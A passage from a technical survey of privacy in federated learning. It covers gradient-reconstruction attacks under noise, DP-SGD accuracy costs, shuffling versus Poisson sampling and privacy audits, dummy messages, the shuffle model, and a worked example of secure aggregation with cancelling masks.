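The paper concludes that algebraic recovery is still possible under large noise, which is true of some words. A score of 0.2 is weaker evidence that whole sentences can be recovered, because it can come largely from common words such as "the".

### Why some attacks tolerate more noise

Attacks that test for exact equality, such as *SPEAR*, peeling and the basic form of *DAGER*, fail first, because any amount of noise makes every entry non-zero and gives every matrix full rank. The client-side attack of Shrikanth and colleagues recovered nothing at any noise level they tried.

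A language model stores its vocabulary as a table with one row per token, and without noise only the rows of tokens in the client's text receive a gradient. Noise makes every row nonzero, but an attacker can often still identify those tokens by looking for rows longer than a threshold. GPT-2's table has about 50,000 rows of 768 entries. If the noise in each entry has standard deviation s, the row of an absent token has a length of about 28s, and the longest of 50,000 such rows is only about 31s. A token that is present therefore stands out once its clean row is longer than about 13s, even though the noise in that row is about twice as long.

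In the attention matrices, too, a signal concentrated in a few directions can stand out from the noise while being much shorter than the noise as a whole. Noise with standard deviation s per entry has a total length of 768s on a 768×768 matrix, but it is spread over all directions, with no more than about 55s in any one.

Redundancy also helps the attacker, because each neuron in a layer can give a noisy copy of the same input. The single neuron from the first section had a bias gradient of −0.4. With noise of 0.1 on each entry, dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives each pixel an error of 0.25 or more. If the layer has 100 neurons with bias gradients of that size, the attacker can combine their copies and reduce the error to about 0.03.

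Liu and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer networks. The part of the reconstruction error that comes from noise is of the order of

s · √(d/m)

where d is again the input size and m the number of neurons. They also proved a lower bound that scales in the same way with d and m, so no cleverer attack can escape the dependence. Quadrupling the width of the network halves the error at the same noise per entry.

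This advantage disappears if the noise grows with the gradient. In Liu and colleagues' setting, differential privacy requires a noise variance proportional to m, so the two effects of width cancel. A fixed noise level that protects a small model can therefore fail on a larger one, while a fixed noise multiplier after clipping avoids this problem.

Separate layers can also carry the same information. *AEGIS* reports that, on GPT-2, adding noise only to the vocabulary table left *DAGER*'s score at 1.00, because the attack could still use the attention layers. Freezing only the attention layers, so that they had no gradient, left the score at 0.51. Doing both lowered it to 0.03.

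Prior knowledge leaves the attacker with fewer unknowns to recover, so noise hinders the attack less. ROG, introduced by Yue and colleagues in 2023, was an early demonstration that clients could not rely on altering their gradients for protection. It searches for a compressed representation of the image, which has far fewer unknowns than the pixels, and then uses a generative network to clean up the result. Luo and colleagues later ran it on 224×224 photographs in batches of 16. Gaussian noise of 0.1 reduced its score from 17.2 to 14.6 dB, a much smaller drop than in their CIFAR-10 test, although the reconstructions were already poor without noise.

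They also trained a network to turn noisy gradients directly into images, using surrogate data from the same distribution as the client's. Against noise of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, this attack scored 15.9 dB, three decibels more than gradient matching achieved against noise of 0.03. The LPIPS was about the same, at 0.57 and 0.58, so the learned attack probably produced better averages rather than recognisable pictures. An attacker who already has similar data may still have reason to attack, because a server may know what chest X-rays look like in general and still want to see one patient's. Luo and colleagues think such an attacker has little reason to attack, and therefore regard the assumption of surrogate data as impractical.

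### Can an attacker remove the noise?

An attacker who knows the method can undo many other alterations. Luo and colleagues adapted the cosine attack to several defences and tested it on handwritten digits. When a client sets the smallest 90% of gradient entries to zero, the attacker applies the same zeros to its dummy gradient, which raises the PSNR from 12.9 to 36.1 dB. When a defence inserts a random vector into the model, the attacker searches for that vector along with the image, which raises the PSNR from 3.6 to 57.4 dB.

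The same method worked on a form of quantisation (rounding) that hides the range of the values, raising the PSNR from 4.3 to 45.7 dB. This weakens the case for quantisation, which did best in the comparison by Du and colleagues.

Independent noise on every entry has as many unknowns as the gradient itself. Luo and colleagues show why it does not help an attacker to simulate the noise, add it to the dummy gradient many times and average the results. The client drew its noise only once, and averaging n simulated draws does not remove that noise. It adds a small error, which raises the total variance from s² to s²(1 + 1/n).

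An attacker can still average over several updates that depend on the same data, as in the previous section. Most of the evidence here comes from single-round tests, so it overstates how well noise protects a client that takes part often.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

Training depends on recovering the average gradient of many examples from the noise, while an attacker has to recover the contribution of one. A larger batch strengthens the average signal but not any single example's contribution. This is the main reason private training loses little accuracy on large datasets but a lot on small ones.

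Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, looked for the smallest noise multiplier that could give meaningful protection. Suppose a record takes part in one of the M batches in a pass over the data, and the attacker knows its clipped gradient and everything else in the batches. In each round the attacker subtracts what it knows and measures how far the remainder extends in the direction of the record's gradient. If the record is absent, it has M readings of pure noise, and the largest is usually below σC√(2 ln M). If the record is present, one reading centres on C. When σ is below

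1 / √(2 ln M)

the record's reading tends to stand out from all the noise. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is 0.29. An attacker who raises the alarm whenever a reading exceeds C then catches at least half of the records that are present, with false alarms in under 12% of cases where the record is absent.

More data barely lowers this floor, which is still 0.17 with 5.8 billion images and batches of 256. Reaching the floor also does not make training private. For the CIFAR-10 case, an exact calculation gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25.

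Even this weak noise reduced accuracy sharply. The table shows Ertan and van Dijk's results for a ResNet-18 after 25 passes over CIFAR-10, with σ at the floor for each batch size. The third column gives the estimated length of the noise relative to the longest average gradient that clipping allows.

| Batch size | σ | Noise length ÷ C | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
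| 128 | 0.29 | about 8 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | about 2 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | about 0.4 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

The accuracy loss shrinks as the norm of the noise falls relative to that of the gradient, even though σ rises. The largest batch performs poorly even without noise because it allows only about 12 updates per pass over the data. On a text classification task with a much larger model, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.6%.

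These figures probably overstate how much accuracy must be lost. Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning rate and other settings for training without noise, then tuned only the clipping norm for the private runs. They say they were not trying to reach the best possible accuracy. Their theorem is also limited to a single pass over the data, and extending it to several passes remains an open problem.

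Small datasets are the hardest to protect. *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) studies image classifiers that reuse a pretrained network and train only new final layers on 10 to 40 images. The attacker knows the finished weights, the training method and the kind of data, but never sees a gradient. It trains 2.56 million imitation classifiers on similar images, and another network then learns to produce a training image from a classifier's weights.

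The attack's success rate is how often it came close to a real training image, under a criterion by which only 1% of its reconstructions would have matched an unrelated dataset by chance. With 10 images and no noise, the rate was 43% for handwritten digits and 22% for CIFAR-10. With 40 images, it was about 5% for both.

To reduce the rate to 1.5%, the developer had to train with an ε of at most 7.2 for 10 images of digits and 15.5 for 10 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks. With 40 images, it fell by slightly more than 10 points. A server that sees every update has more information than this attacker, so stopping it would take at least as much noise.

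At the other end of the scale, Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD and released it in 2025. Its privacy guarantee is ε = 2 per 1,024-token sequence, and it performs about as well as non-private models did roughly five years earlier. McKenna and colleagues' 2025 work on scaling private language models guided the training. They found that private training should use a smaller model and much larger batches than non-private training, but a phone or a small clinic cannot run such large batches on its own.

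Adding noise can also slow training. Luo and colleagues measured training two to three times slower on two small graphics boards, because the device has to generate a random number for every entry. On a Raspberry Pi, training was already so slow that the extra time was negligible.

### Placing the noise more carefully

If some gradient entries reveal more than others, uniform noise reduces accuracy more than necessary. Chen, Gürsoy and Lei propose fitting the noise to each parameter. Luo and colleagues tried a simple version of this, adding noise of 0.03 to either the largest 20% of the entries or the smallest 80%. Adding it to the smallest 80% gave both higher accuracy and worse reconstructions.

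However, the test used an ordinary attack. The largest 20% of the entries were clean, and an attacker who matched only those would face the same problem as the attacker who defeated pruning. Noise that varies between parameters must not leave any group of entries clean enough to attack on its own.

Outpost, a defence by Wang, Hugh and Li, adapts its noise to the leakage risk measured during local training and combines it with pruning. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy was close to that of training without a defence, but it protected less than uniform noise. On handwritten characters, the attack's reconstructions had a PSNR of 23.3 dB with Outpost and 12.1 dB with uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, Outpost protected less by PSNR (18.0 dB compared with 12.8 dB) but slightly more by LPIPS. As with Wei and colleagues' 2023 method, the noise depends on the data, so the standard privacy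 calculation does not apply.

*AEGIS* bases its defence on its account of redundant layers. The client freezes the attention layers, then adds noise to the vocabulary table and to the first matrix of each feed-forward block. It sets the noise in proportion to the average length of the gradient rows that carry a signal, and it can also shrink the real gradient. This fixes the ratio of noise to signal in advance, which a flat noise level does not do. On GPT-2, perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell from 26.0 to 25.6.

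The evidence for this defence has several weaknesses. The paper states that the defence reduces *DAGER*'s score to at most 0.005 for every model, but its own table lists values between 0.02 and 0.09. The main threat model assumes an attacker who does not know about the defence, although separate tests cover some attackers who do. In a test of only a few sentences, a gradient-matching attack still partly worked. Its score fell from 0.66 to 0.28 on film reviews but rose from 0.39 to 0.53 on dialogues. The defence has no differential privacy guarantee, and the paper leaves repeated rounds and stronger methods of removing noise to future work.

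In SVDefense, from Luo and colleagues, the client splits each layer's gradient matrix into components ordered by size and sends only the largest, without adding noise. It sends fewer components when a few dominate the matrix, which tends to happen when the client's data is unbalanced between classes. On keyword recognition, SVDefense reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 78.0% without a defence and 53.5% with Gaussian noise. It also left attackers with the worst reconstructions on most measures and cut communication by 24% to 49%.

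Keeping only the largest component of the gradient does not protect a single example's input to a fully connected layer. The layer's weight gradient is the output derivatives multiplied by the input. This product has only one component, so the defence removes nothing and an attacker can read the input up to its scale. Luo and colleagues did not test this case, but used convolutional networks and a vision transformer, where the first layer mixes many patches. Their theorem does not rule out this failure, because it limits how much worse an attack can become but does not prove that it must become worse.

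### Is noise without a strong guarantee worth adding?

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy is a stricter condition than is needed to stop reconstruction. Their example is a simple linear model whose gradient reveals only the sum of the inputs in a batch. Releasing this gradient provides no differential privacy, yet nobody can separate the inputs without other information about them. They propose setting each defence to the same loss of accuracy and comparing how well the defences resist the strongest available attack.

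Several results support using weaker noise. Maciazek and Allison stopped their attack on 40 CIFAR-10 images with an ε of about 42, which is far too high to give a useful privacy guarantee. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, gradient matching began to work well only when ε was above 100. A developer who cannot accept the accuracy loss from a small ε may therefore still get real protection against someone trying to rebuild an unfamiliar photograph.

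The argument against relying on weak noise is that such tests show only that the attacks tried so far fail, whereas a guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The gradient-altering defences that Luo and colleagues broke had all looked effective against the standard attack. Weak noise is also least useful against an attacker with a shortlist of candidates, and a σ of 0.29 lowered accuracy by almost 40 points.

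Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the client is protecting. For a detailed image that the attacker knows little about, in a few rounds of training, moderate noise is probably worth the loss in accuracy even at a large ε. A diagnosis, a phone number or a short message has so few possible values that a large ε gives little protection. In either case the client should clip each example before adding noise, because otherwise nobody can calculate how the protection will weaken over later rounds.

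## Shuffled batches and random sampling

The ε of a training run depends on the sampling probability as well as the noise, because an attacker who cannot tell which steps used an example learns less from each step. Developers often rely on shuffling to create this uncertainty, but "shuffling" can refer to several operations that protect against different things.

### What shuffling can mean

Reordering the examples inside a batch gives no protection, because the gradient is a sum over the examples and does not depend on their order. The two inputs from the section on larger batches produce weight gradients of (−0.17, −0.33, −0.23) in either order.

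Reshuffling the data between passes changes which examples share a batch, but this makes no difference to an attacker who has a single clean gradient. The gradient of a batch of 20 still mixes information from 20 inputs, and an attack such as *SPEAR* recovers them, whichever they are.

An intermediary can also shuffle many clients' messages before they reach the server, an arrangement called the shuffle model. This hides who sent each message but leaves its content unchanged.

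### Watching several passes

Without noise, reshuffling can even help an attacker who sees many rounds. Suppose a client trains on four examples in batches of two, with a learning rate so small that the model barely changes. Let a, b, c and d stand for the examples' gradients. If the order is fixed, the attacker sees the same two sums, a + b and c + d, in every pass. With reshuffling, three passes could produce these sums:

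- a + b and c + d
- a + c and b + d
- a + d and b + c

Suppose four examples have gradients a, b, c and d, and an attacker sees the summed gradient of each batch of two over three passes, with the examples paired differently each time. Adding the three sums that contain a gives 3a + b + c + d. Subtracting the total of any one pass leaves 2a, so the attacker has the gradient of a single example. The attacker doesn't know which sums contain a, but there are only eight ways to pick one sum from each pass, and four of them isolate an example. In real training the model changes between passes, so each example's gradient changes too and the other terms no longer cancel exactly.

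Reshuffling gives real protection when there is enough noise to make it difficult to tell which batch holds the target, because the attacker has to find that batch again in every pass. If the order is fixed, an attacker who knows which batch holds the target can average out the noise over the passes, as the section on noise explains.

### Privacy amplification

The standard way to create uncertainty about which examples are in a batch is Poisson sampling, which selects each example independently with probability q. DP-SGD does this at the start of every iteration. The resulting improvement in the privacy guarantee is called privacy amplification.

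Suppose a step is ε-differentially private when the target is certain to be in the batch. No output is then more than e^ε times as likely with the target as without it. With sampling, the target is absent with probability 1 − q, in which case the output has the same distribution as if the target had never been in the data. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore at most 1 − q + q·e^ε, and the sampled step has a privacy loss of

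ε′ = ln(1 + q·(e^ε − 1))

*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) gives the two limits of this formula. For small ε, ε′ is about q·ε, so sampling 1% of the data (q = 0.01) reduces an ε of 0.1 to 0.001. For large ε, ε′ is about ε − ln(1/q), so the same sampling reduces an ε of 10 only to 5.4. When the noise is weak, the target's contribution is visible in whichever step used it, so an attacker's not knowing the step in advance gives little protection.

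Under the approximation of Abadi and colleagues from the section on noise, ε over a whole run grows in proportion to q/σ. Halving the sampling probability q therefore halves the noise needed for the same ε and number of steps, as long as σ does not become too small. With a million examples, 5,000 steps and an average batch of 1,000, a noise multiplier of 0.75 is enough for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Without amplification, against an attacker who knew which five steps used the target, the same guarantee would need a multiplier of about 9.4.

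The stronger privacy guarantee from random sampling, called amplification, holds only against people who cannot see which examples or clients were chosen. A client that samples its own examples can hide its choices from the server. When the server samples clients for a cohort, it knows who takes part, and in Google's system the operator can see which uploads each round uses. Amplification then applies only to people who see nothing but the published model.

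### Why shuffling is weaker than Poisson sampling

Poisson sampling is inconvenient because it needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data does not fit in memory, and because its batches vary in size. Some software recompiles the program whenever the batch size changes, and Google's TPU chips require fixed sizes. Most developers therefore shuffle the data once per pass and split it into equal batches.

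Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, point out that many developers who shuffle their batches still report the ε of Poisson sampling. The practice goes back to Abadi and colleagues, who shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. The difference in ε between the two methods can be large, although it seemed harmless.

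With shuffling, each example appears exactly once per pass, so the batches depend on one another. Chua and colleagues built a worst case to show what this dependence reveals. Every example except the target has a clipped gradient of length C pointing in the opposite direction to the target's. With batches of 100, and sums measured along the target's direction in units of C, a batch without the target sums to −100. The target's batch has only 99 other examples, so it sums to −98, or to −99 if the target's record is blank and contributes zero. One batch therefore differs from the rest by 2 if the target took part and by 1 if it did not.

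Under Poisson sampling, the target's presence in a batch does not affect how many other examples are in it. An attacker who knows exactly which other examples each batch contains can subtract their contributions, leaving noise plus a signal of 1 in the target's batch, or noise alone if the target is absent. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 batches, the highest reading from noise alone is about 1.9, so a signal of 1 is hard to detect. Under shuffling, the target takes a place that another example would otherwise fill, which can double the signal to 2, and a signal of 2 often exceeds every reading from noise alone.

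The table shows the resulting ε for one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise multiplier | Poisson sampling | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, training in a fixed, known order has an ε of 10.997, so shuffling added almost no privacy. The gap can also appear in δ, which at σ = 0.4 and ε = 4 is below 0.000012 with Poisson sampling and at least 0.226 with shuffling.

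Shuffling never gives a weaker privacy guarantee than a fixed order, so a developer who shuffles can correctly report the fixed-order guarantee. At very large values of ε, Poisson sampling gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed order, because it can by chance select the same example in several steps of one pass.

These figures are lower bounds on the privacy loss from shuffling and come from an artificial dataset. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the bounds to several passes over the data and compared the accuracy of trained models. Shuffling and Poisson sampling gave similar accuracy at the same noise multiplier. With the noise set for the same ε, shuffling gave lower accuracy at small ε, even though the bounds favoured it.

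### Auditing shuffled training

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* by attacking shuffled DP-SGD. They trained small models many times on 10,000 records. Half of the runs included a target record, and the other half replaced it with a blank record whose gradient was zero. The attacker had to tell whether a run had included the target record.

The attacker sees every noisy update and computes its component along the target's gradient, which gives one number per batch. It does not know which batch holds the target, so it calculates how likely the numbers are for each possible position and averages the results. It repeats this for the blank record and takes the ratio of the two averages. The researchers converted the attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

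They gave the attacker three levels of power. The weakest attacker chooses only the target's gradient. A stronger one also chooses one gradient in each of the other batches and points it the opposite way, which marks those batches much as in Chua and colleagues' example. The strongest chooses every gradient, which would ruin the model, but a differential privacy guarantee has to cover this case.

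For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0, the measured ε was 3.46 with the middle attacker and batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, it was 0.96, so the audit found no violation. The measured ε for the weakest attacker never exceeded the claimed value. An outsider would probably need to contribute its own data to training to become the middle attacker, so ordinary shuffling poses less immediate danger than these figures suggest. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists the lack of a tight analysis of shuffling among the main obstacles to better audits.

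Annamalai and colleagues also tested 101 combinations of noise, steps and passes from two published projects on private training. They used the strongest attacker and a simplified version of DP-SGD that adds up fixed inputs instead of computing gradients. About two thirds of the combinations showed a substantial gap. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Noise multiplier | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
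|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Dialogue (Persona-Chat) | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Photographs of places (Places-365) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The gap nearly disappears in the last row, where the noise is strongest and each pass has only 11 batches.

Code that shuffles incorrectly leaks more. To save memory, some programs shuffle only within a small buffer, so the target record can land only in the first few batches. With a buffer holding 1,000 of the 10,000 records and a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured an ε of 0.29, compared with 0.09 for a full shuffle.

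Other programs cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, so the target is always batched with the same other examples. An attacker who makes the gradients of those examples match the target's, and makes all other gradients point the opposite way, can easily find the target's batch. The audit measured an ε of 1.00 when the claimed value was 0.1. Annamalai and colleagues found this order of operations in 290 public code files, 2.6% of those they compared. The files were for non-private training, so they show how easily the mistake happens but not how often it occurs in private systems.

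### Truncated Poisson sampling

A developer can keep the Poisson guarantee by using Poisson sampling in training. *Scalable DP-SGD* introduced a version with fixed batch sizes. The developer chooses a size B, fills smaller batches with blank examples of zero weight, and drops randomly chosen examples from larger ones. For datasets too large for memory, a separate parallel job prepares the batches before training.

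Padding a batch with blank examples adds computation but does not weaken privacy, because blank examples do not change the sum. Dropping examples is riskier because removing the target from a full batch makes room for another example, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C.

The original analysis avoids this problem by making overflow very rare and adding its probability, multiplied by e^ε, to δ. This wastes computation because the average batch has to be well below the maximum size. With a maximum batch size of 1,000, ε = 1 and 5,000 steps, keeping the addition to δ below 10⁻⁷ limits the average batch to about 800, so about a fifth of each batch is blanks on average.

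Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, showed that the doubled change counts only in the batches that overflow, so the average batch can be closer to the maximum. However, the guarantee then depends on the number of examples in the dataset. Ganesh recommends against using this form of the result when the developer also releases other private statistics about the same data.

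### Random allocation

Poisson sampling also uses the data unevenly. Over one epoch's worth of steps, about 37% of the examples never appear and about 26% appear more than once. Random allocation fixes the number of uses by assigning each example to k of the t steps, chosen at random and independently of the other examples. Because of this independence, the positions of the other examples do not reveal the target's position, whereas with shuffling they do.

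Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, studied random allocation with one step per example. They found that this method is about as easy to implement as shuffling and equally accurate at the same noise multiplier. In practical settings, its privacy amplification is similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. In the earlier example with a million examples, the noise multiplier needed for ε = 1 is 0.74 with random allocation and 0.75 with Poisson sampling.

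Random allocation makes the privacy calculation harder. Under Poisson sampling, the steps are independent and their privacy losses add up. With random allocation, the steps that use an example depend on one another, and the calculation has to add likelihood ratios instead. Because a single analysis can involve more than ten thousand training updates, Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) looked for a more efficient method in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*.

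Training still needs noise even when batches are sampled correctly. Ertan and van Dijk derived a minimum noise multiplier for a shuffled pass, and the same minimum applies to random allocation with one use per example. It also applies to Poisson sampling, up to a constant factor.

### Dummies when batch sizes are visible

Poisson sampling and random allocation both produce batches of random size, and their guarantees assume that nobody sees the sizes. In federated learning, a server can usually count the messages it combines. If it knows that 1,003 other clients contributed to a round and it counts 1,004 messages, it knows that the target took part in that round and can examine it directly, so the amplification is lost.

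Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, hide the number of real contributions in each batch by adding a random number of dummy messages. A dummy is a zero vector with the same kind of noise as a real contribution. The number of dummies is drawn from a public distribution that does not depend on the data. The total count then reveals little about any one client. The paper analyses the counts and the noisy sums together because the same random choices determine both, so adding noise to the counts and accounting for them separately would not work.

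Dummies also solve the truncation problem. For any given count, a missing client means one more dummy in the batch instead of another client's data, so the sum changes by at most C even when the server drops messages. With a million clients and an average batch of 1,000, ε for plain truncation under Ganesh's analysis rose from about 1 to more than 15 as the researchers tried to fill the batches with real data. With dummies, ε stayed close to its value for untruncated sampling over most of the range.

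The overhead is small if the developer tunes the distribution well. In the same setting, about 32 dummies per batch raised ε by less than 1%. With an average batch of 10,000, about 100 dummies were enough. The simplest scheme, in which each client flips a coin every round to decide whether to send a dummy, gives weaker privacy for the same number of dummies.

A more practical drawback is that every client has to stay online for every round, even when it sends no data. Feldman and colleagues also analyse a version in which only the clients that contribute to a batch send dummies to it. With 1,000 contributors and more than 32 dummies per batch, its ε was within about 0.5% of the ordinary version's.

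The guarantee covers removing a person's data while their device keeps sending dummy messages, but it does not hold if the device stops participating. The method also needs secure aggregation, so that the server sees only sums, and an anonymous channel, so that the server cannot use the senders' identities to tell real messages from dummies.

### The shuffle model

In the shuffle model of differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to its report to make the report ε₀-differentially private by itself, then sends it to an intermediary called the shuffler. The shuffler removes the senders' identities, puts the reports in random order and passes them to the server.

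Clients never share clean data with anyone, but they have to trust the shuffler not to tell the server who sent what. If the shuffler and the server collude, each client still has its own ε₀ guarantee.

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, proved how much privacy shuffling adds. Because every report is ε₀-differentially private, any other client is at least e^(−ε₀) times as likely as the target to send a given report. The proof therefore treats each other client as sending, with probability e^(−ε₀), a clone of the target's report. Each clone is equally likely to imitate a report based on the target's real data or one based on the alternative the attacker is considering.

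With a million clients and ε₀ = 4, there are about 18,300 clones. The number of each type varies by about 68 from chance alone, and the target's own report changes it by one. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives an ε of about 0.05. In general, ε is roughly proportional to

√(e^ε₀ · ln(1/δ) / n)

where n is the number of clients. Quadrupling the number of clients halves ε. The amplification disappears when the expected number of clones, n·e^(−ε₀), falls to about ln(1/δ). With a million clients, that happens at an ε₀ of about 11. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) compares the clone argument with an older technique, the privacy blanket, and looks for tighter bounds.

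This theorem does not apply directly to shuffled DP-SGD because it requires noise on every report before shuffling, whereas DP-SGD adds noise once to the sum of a batch. Shuffle-model bounds can be applied to whole noisy batches, but Chua and colleagues found them loose in that setting and useful only when each step is already quite private.

The shuffle model also needs more noise than a trusted server would, because every client's noise ends up in the sum, as with the client-side noise described earlier.

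The server still receives each report separately. If ε₀ is too large to prevent reconstruction, the server can invert each gradient, and a recognisable face in the reconstructed image identifies the sender even if the shuffler has removed the name.

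## Secure aggregation and its trust assumptions

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot invert individual ones. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a protocol for phones, which lose their connection without warning and cannot contact one another directly. They also wanted phones to upload at most about twice as much data as they would without protection.

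### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 100, for example, 130 becomes 30 and −3 becomes 97.

Suppose three clients hold the values 12, 30 and 25. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 41, clients 1 and 3 share 77, and clients 2 and 3 share 8.

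| Client | Value | Masks | Total | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +41 and +77 | 130 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | −41 and +8 | −3 | 97 |
| 3 | 25 | −77 and −8 | −60 | 40 |

The three messages add up to 167, which wraps to 67, the true total. The masks cancel because each one was added once and subtracted once.

Many other sets of values could have produced the same messages. If the clients had held 20, 22 and 25, with masks of 33, 77 and 8, the server would have received the same three numbers. Every set of values that adds up to 67 produces these messages under some set of masks, and all masks are equally likely, so the server learns only the total.

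A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging that many random numbers, two clients agree on a short seed, and each expands it into the same long list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which works even though the server relays all their messages. As an example with small numbers, suppose everyone knows 5 and 23, and all calculations are modulo 23. Client 1 secretly picks 3 and publishes 5³, which is 10. Client 2 secretly picks 7 and publishes 5⁷, which is 17. Client 1 then computes 17³ and client 2 computes 10⁷, and both get 14. The server receives 10 and 17, but with numbers of realistic size it has no practical way to compute the shared secret from them.

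### Dropouts and late messages

Suppose client 3 loses its connection before it sends its message. The server has 30 and 97, which add up to 27 modulo 100, but the true sum for clients 1 and 2 is 42. The two sums differ because the masks these clients share with client 3, 77 and 8, have not cancelled. If the server knew these masks, it could subtract 85 from 27 and get −58, which wraps to 42.

If the server asked clients 1 and 2 for these two masks, more clients might drop out before answering, and the server would have to start another recovery for them. To avoid this, each client gives the others pieces of its secret key in advance, using Shamir secret sharing. Any t pieces are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. With t = 2, the secret is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on that line. Two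 points determine the line, but a single point leaves every height possible. Larger values of t use curves instead of lines.

This recovery method reveals client 3's value if client 3 was only slow. Client 3's message, 40, arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks. The server adds 85, gets 125, and learns that client 3 holds 25. A malicious server could cause this by claiming that client 3 had dropped out.

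Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and gives the other clients pieces of that mask's seed as well. Suppose the second masks are 15, 52 and 60, so the messages become 45, 49 and 0. For each client, the server can ask the others for pieces of either the second mask's seed or the key behind the pairwise masks, and an honest client never hands over both. If all three messages arrive on time, the server recovers the second masks, which total 127, and subtracts them from the messages' total of 94 to get −33, or 67 modulo 100. If it has declared client 3 missing, it recovers client 3's pairwise masks instead. If client 3's message, 0, then arrives late, removing those masks leaves 85, which is client 3's value of 25 plus a second mask the server does not know.

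### The protocol in order

1. Each client creates two pairs of keys, one for encrypting messages to other clients and one for generating masks. It sends the public keys to the server, which passes the full list to everyone.
2. Each client picks the seed of its second mask. It splits this seed and its secret mask key into pieces, encrypts one piece of each for every other client, and sends them through the server.
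3. Each client adds all its masks to its update and sends the result.
4. The server tells the clients whose updates arrived. Each client signs this list, and the server passes the signatures round.
5. Each client sends the server its pieces of the second-mask seeds of clients whose updates arrived and of the mask keys of those that dropped out. The server removes the remaining masks and obtains the sum.

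The fourth step and the signatures are needed only against a malicious server, which might tell some clients that client 3 delivered its update and others that it did not. It could then collect both kinds of pieces. Clients therefore answer in the last step only if at least t of them have signed the same list.

The threshold t has to be high enough that two conflicting lists cannot both get t signatures. An honest client signs one list, but a client that colludes with the server can sign both. With n clients, of which c collude, the server can collect at most n + c signatures, so the protocol needs

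2t > n + c

With 1,000 clients and a threshold of t = 667, every sum the server learns includes at least 334 honest clients, even if up to 333 clients collude with it. But the round fails if more than 333 clients drop out. A threshold of 501 would tolerate 499 dropouts, but would be safe only if at most one client colluded.

### Turning gradients into whole numbers

Gradient entries are positive and negative fractions, while the masks work on whole numbers from zero up to the modulus. The clients therefore agree on a range from −A to A and on L evenly spaced levels within it. Each client cuts off any entry outside the range and rounds the rest to the nearest level:

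level = round((g + A) · (L − 1) / 2A)

With A = 1 and 256 levels, a gradient entry of −0.32 becomes 87, which converts back to −0.318. The rounding error is at most 0.004, or at most 0.000016 with 65,536 levels.

Cutting off large entries can do more damage than rounding. The range must be the same for every client, so someone has to choose it before the round starts. Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation*, point out that many engineers have little idea how large the entries will be. Secure aggregation makes this harder to find out, because engineers see only the sum, after any large entries have been cut off. If the range is too wide, the rounding levels are too far apart.

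The modulus must also exceed the largest possible total. If the three clients had held 62, 80 and 25, the server would still have computed 67, although the total was 167. With 1,024 clients and 65,536 levels, each entry takes 26 bits instead of 16, which makes the upload 1.6 times larger before any cryptographic overhead. The relative overhead increases with heavier compression, and an update rounded to one bit per entry needs 11 under secure aggregation.

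The 2019 method adjusts the spacing of the levels automatically. All clients first apply the same random rotation to their updates, which spreads large values over many entries and makes the entries follow a bell curve. They then let large values wrap round instead of cutting them off, which does no harm as long as the total stays within the range. The server uses the spread of the summed entries to estimate how many have wrapped, and adjusts the spacing for the next round. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a modulus of 256 and ten clients per round, allowing almost no wrapping made the levels so coarse that accuracy fell.

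Many other compression methods don't work with masks, because the server has to add up the compressed updates before it can decompress them. For example, if each client keeps only its largest entries, the positions differ between clients, and the server adds together values for different parameters. In *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning*, Prasad, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) solve this by giving all clients the same random choice of entries and the same rounding scale. Using these techniques and a stronger method that needs a modified protocol, they compressed uploads by up to 40 times with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

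### What the 2017 protocol costs

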